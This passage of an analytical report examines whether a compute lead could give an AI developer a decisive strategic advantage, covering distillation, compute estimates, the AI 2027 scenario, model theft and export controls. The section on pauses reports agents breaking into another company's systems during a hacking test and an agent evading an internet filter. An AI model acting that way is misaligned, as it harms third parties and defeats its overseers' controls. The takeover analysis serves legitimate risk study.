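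Researchers who change jobs take such knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others move from universities and small companies to the largest developers, which pay more. Epoch AI puts typical pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. These moves therefore spread ideas, but they do not clearly favour the developers that are behind.

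Followers that copy methods still need a lot of compute for experiments, as the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show. Building on a downloadable model saves far more compute than copying methods, because the follower doesn't have to repeat the original training. This is common in the sample Mertens and colleagues studied, which has 770 models built on 211 base models. A small developer's model can therefore appear in the data with a large amount of compute that another company paid for.

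A downloaded model still needs chips to run. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 accelerators. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Users with little hardware therefore get a given capability considerably later than the headline lags imply.

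### Whether distillation can take a follower past the leader

Distillation probably does more to help followers catch up than any of these methods except downloading a finished model, because a leader gains little by imitating weaker models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and says that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, 10 million would total 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

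DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 4 billion tokens. The results show how much of a teacher's ability a smaller model can absorb:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

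None of the distilled models matched the teacher, and the smaller ones fell far short. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

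A follower that only imitates the leader has no reason to expect better answers than the leader's. To pass the leader, it has to add something, such as a better algorithm, new data or its own reinforcement learning. Distillation can make that easier by bringing the follower close to the frontier using little compute, which leaves more for its own improvements. But reinforcement learning across many kinds of task requires practice problems, software and a lot of trial and error, so the leader's larger supply of compute is again an advantage. A follower could overtake with an idea as important as reasoning training, if the leader were slow to copy it. Epoch AI doesn't rule this out, though it notes that reasoning training itself was found by OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

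The time needed to train a model also delays followers. If a new training run takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would still be three months behind when its own model was ready. The shortest measured lags are about that long. This may be a coincidence, since a company can distil into an existing model more quickly, but it suggests that followers could do little to shorten the lag further by copying faster.

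Leaders can also make their models harder to imitate. Some already hide their reasoning models' chains of thought, and they could restrict their strongest models to selected customers or internal use. A leader that used such a model in its own research would benefit before any follower could train on the model's outputs. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

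## Whether a compute lead can become a decisive advantage

The company with the best AI product can change within months, as Anthropic's brief lead over OpenAI in early 2026 showed. A lasting market lead is more valuable, like the one Google has held in web search for over twenty years, even though anyone can switch to a rival. Neither kind of lead lets a company dictate terms to its competitors, let alone to governments.

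In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean something much stronger, a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The level required depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. A company or state might therefore be able to cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage.

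The argument that compute could lead to one goes like this:

1. One developer gets much more compute than anyone else.
2. The extra compute gives it better models.
3. The developer uses those models to speed up its own research.
4. Its lead grows faster than its methods and models leak to rivals.
5. It turns the lead into power that rivals can't answer.

The conclusion depends on every step. Even if each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous ones had, the chance that all of them hold would be only 17 per cent. Step 2 holds on average, but xAI and Meta have each bought a great deal of compute without getting the best model.

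### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest public estimates of how much compute each developer uses. They cover research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the peak speed of a developer's chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
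|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

No developer was far ahead in compute. The central estimate for OpenAI is 10 per cent above DeepMind's, but the intervals overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, a 1.5-fold lead equals about three months of progress.

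These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that choose which posts Instagram users see. But the leaders' share is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent between them and those growth rates continued, they would use about 80 per cent within five years.

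According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to 5 million H100s, mostly in the form of its own TPU chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest US owners. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone used. The figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

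China's share looks larger when measured by power capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5 per cent. If the two Epoch AI figures describe the same chips, Chinese-owned chips deliver only about 40 per cent as much computing per watt as chips owned elsewhere. The *Compute Forecast* also reports that the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, assumes the United States has 87 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2026 and China 11 per cent.

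### Owners, tenants and governments

Google owns more compute than any other company in the AI race, but only part of it goes to its AI lab, DeepMind. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets slightly less than half. If Google gave DeepMind all its installed compute, around 4 million H100-equivalents, DeepMind would have 2.3 times as much as OpenAI, but Google would have to turn away paying customers, including Anthropic.

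OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, which lets them expand without building data centres but leaves them dependent on companies that also compete with them. So far, the owners have preferred collecting rent to withholding chips from competitors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major specialist AI developer to own most of its compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

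That deal reverses the argument's first two steps. Anthropic could afford a rival's chips because its models were selling well, with annualised revenue up from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. This could still entrench a leader, but through sales rather than faster research.

A government could override all of these contracts by requisitioning data centres on its territory or telling chip-makers whom to supply. That would greatly favour the United States. A Chinese national project that pooled every chip Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 would have had about as much compute as Meta's AI laboratory. Smaller powers may want chips to protect themselves. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute.

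### The leading company in AI 2027

The best-known worked example of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much compute this would involve.

Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, so that the world's stock would rise about 2.25-fold a year. It would reach 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027, ten times the level of March 2025. The leading company would also take a larger share of that stock. For illustration, Dean made OpenAI the leader:

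| User | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, for advanced AI | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, for advanced AI | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, for advanced AI | 4% | 6% |

Dean's summary gives the leader a slightly lower share, 15 to 20 per cent. Even in this scenario, the leader has only 1.25 times as much compute as Google, a lead worth about two months at ordinary rates of progress. It wins by using its compute for research, and doesn't need to own most of the chips.

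Dean projects that by late 2027 the company will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, up from 4 per cent in 2024. The share for serving customers will fall from 33 to 13 per cent, and the share for training will fall from 40 to 20 per cent. The company will use another 6 per cent to run 600,000 copies of AI researchers. Dean doesn't allocate more to the copies because they would then run short of compute for experiments, a bottleneck that also appears in the economic models of AI research.

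Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and its starting point is doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, which suggests that experiments already used far more than 4 per cent of the total. If so, OpenAI had less room to speed up research by moving compute from other work to experiments.

The forecasts of total supply have held up better. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip-makers had sold about 20 million. OpenAI's internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for its data centres in 2027 is close to the 10 gigawatts Dean predicts for the leading company.

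### How a lead of months could grow

In the scenario, AI speeds up progress in algorithms fourfold in the first quarter of 2027, tenfold in the second, 50-fold in the third and 2,000-fold in the fourth. Consider a rival that follows exactly the same path as the leader, but one month or three months later. The gap between them at the end of each quarter, measured in years of progress at the ordinary human pace, would be:

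| Quarter of 2027 | Speed-up | Gap if the rival is one month behind | Gap if it is three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4× | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| Second | 10× | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Third | 50× | 4.2 years | 12.5 years |
| Fourth | 2,000× | 167 years | 500 years |

Some people think a small lead could become decisive because the difference in what the companies' AI systems can do becomes enormous, even though the trailing company stays the same number of months behind.

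The last row can't be taken literally. If ordinary progress means a threefold gain in efficiency each year, 500 years of it would multiply efficiency by about 10²³⁸. Algorithms would reach some limit long before that, and Dean expects efficiency to approach such limits by the end of 2027. The rival would reach the limit a few weeks or months after the leader, and the ratio of their compute would again determine the difference between them. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to use those weeks or months to do something the rival couldn't undo.

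The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measures its forecasters had predicted was about 65 per cent as fast as they expected. At that pace, and allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of in 2027. Compute was mostly on schedule, but the forecasters doubted that anyone had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. AI had also sped up research less than they expected. The AI Futures Project reports that a few months later its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

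The scenario placed OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project now puts the lead among the top US companies at zero to two months. This change matters most here because, at a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, while a one-month lead is worth ten months.

Kokotajlo still expects the field to narrow. Replying to a reader who saw models regularly overtaking one another, he wrote that winner-take-all dynamics would intensify once AI began to accelerate its own development, because returns to scale are strong (AI Futures Project). He and the reader could both be right, since the overtaking happened while AI contributed little to research. But his prediction depends on a feedback loop that, on the central estimates, was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026.

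### Stolen models

A leader's methods can leak through staff and published work, but stealing the finished model would be much faster. The AI Futures Project runs war games that start in April 2027 of its scenario, when China has already stolen the leading model's weights (its trained parameters) and is running its own copy. According to AI 2027, leading companies are unlikely to have security good enough to prevent such a theft in the near future.

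In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader objected to Amodei's hope of a US monopoly on the most powerful models, arguing that China and several other countries could steal the first ones almost immediately. Another replied that the thieves probably wouldn't have enough compute to run them competitively.

By Dean's figures, the leading company uses about 400,000 H100-equivalents to run its AI researchers in early 2027. That is 40 per cent of the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, so a national effort could probably match it. Matching the company's experiments would be harder, because they take about 1 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter and over 5 million by the end of the year. Someone who stole the leader's models could therefore start level with it and still fall behind. If models are easy to steal, a lead in algorithms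 is worth less and a lead in compute is worth more.

### Chips, power and pauses

A leader's compute can't grow faster than the world's for long. Dean expected high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor to limit chip production until the end of 2027. After that, a shortage of silicon wafers would cut growth in production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Supply was already tight in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent.

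Money would also limit growth once the largest developers used most of the world's chips, because their compute could then keep quadrupling only if total investment more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth, since investment may already be around $1 trillion in 2027. Electricity is a smaller obstacle in Dean's forecast, in which AI uses less than 4 per cent of US generating capacity at the end of 2027.

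Slower growth in chip supply doesn't remove a company's lead, but it makes the lead harder to widen, because the company can gain chips only by outbidding others.

Safety concerns may also keep a developer from using all of its chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Anthropic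 had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Leads are short enough for these pauses to matter, since two weeks is a quarter of a two-month lead. The company with the most capable models is also likely to run into dangerous behaviour first, and its followers can catch up while it pauses. If the leaders pause together, their ranking may not change, but they all lose ground to any rival that keeps training. During a pause, a developer can use its chips to serve customers with older models, but that doesn't extend its lead.

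### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to stop the argument's first step from working in China's favour. The dispute about these controls is the same dispute about efficiency, applied to competition between countries.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls on chips more important, because the United States and China will both apply the same efficient methods and the one with more chips will still have better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he expected a bipolar world in which both countries had such AI, and he feared that China could take the lead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get them, he thought the United States and its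 allies would have such AI to themselves for a time, and might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

Amodei's argument treats AI development as both a race, in which shared efficiency gains don't weaken the controls, and a threshold, which gets easier to reach every year. Suppose the first such system took 3 million H100-equivalents to develop. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, 1 million would be enough a year later, about as many as Chinese companies owned in 2025. In this hypothetical case, the controls would delay China by a year, or less if its stock of chips kept growing. Amodei says his estimates already allow for the usual fall in costs, but this only addresses when the threshold is first crossed, not how soon others follow.

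Critics reply that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently and creates a protected market for Chinese chip-makers. Events since 2025 give them some support. After the US government tightened its rules on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China, official Nvidia exports paused. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, although Epoch AI cautions that the comparison uses rated speeds, which may differ from real performance.

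Huawei could have moved into first place because Nvidia's sales stopped, so its rise doesn't show that China ended up with more compute. China's share of the world's compute has fallen. The controls may still backfire later, if sales that would have gone to Nvidia help Huawei improve its chips. Dean assumed that Chinese chips would still be about three years behind Nvidia's in 2027.

Smuggling weakens the export controls but doesn't negate them. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s reached China illicitly in 2024, as well as reports of large shipments in 2025. It doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the compute gap. Amodei had similarly argued that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $100 billion can't. Renting computing capacity abroad may be a larger loophole, since it lets a Chinese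 company use chips without importing them.

Chinese models have stayed an average of seven months behind with about a twentieth of the world's chips. That gap is consistent with both the critics' view that the controls have failed to keep China far behind and Amodei's view that they have kept it from drawing level. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unrestricted supply. They are also short of money. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so lifting the controls wouldn't by itself let them buy chips on the same scale. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, which is more advanced than the H20, and Chinese orders for it could show how much of the shortage the controls had caused.

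### From better AI to power over rivals

The last step, from a lead in AI research to a decisive advantage, has the least evidence. A developer could get far ahead in AI research and gain much less elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, from broad ones that are valuable in the wider economy. In their models, narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones. Weapons, factories and medicines also have to be built and tested in the physical world, and even a faster researcher has to wait for the results.

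The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial precedent. The United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, and historians can debate whether it was unable to or chose not to. In either case, its superior weapon did not let it dominate the world. An AI system that could disable a rival's data centres without a war might be easier to use than a bomb, but the rival would have strong reason to threaten retaliation, and its existing weapons would still work.

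A company's own government is a further obstacle. Data centres that draw 10 gigawatts are impossible to hide and depend on public grids, and the company's staff are subject to national law. If the government believed the company was close to a decisive strategic advantage, it could take over the project and gain that advantage itself.

However, governments might not act in time. In the AI Futures Project's war games, governments consider extreme measures once AI begins to automate research, but in some rounds they are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company (AI 2027). The players are acting out a scenario, so the games can't show how likely this is, but they suggest that a company's chances depend on secrecy and speed as well as on its chips. A government that learned of the lead months later, after building the company's AI into its own defences, would find it much harder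 to intervene.
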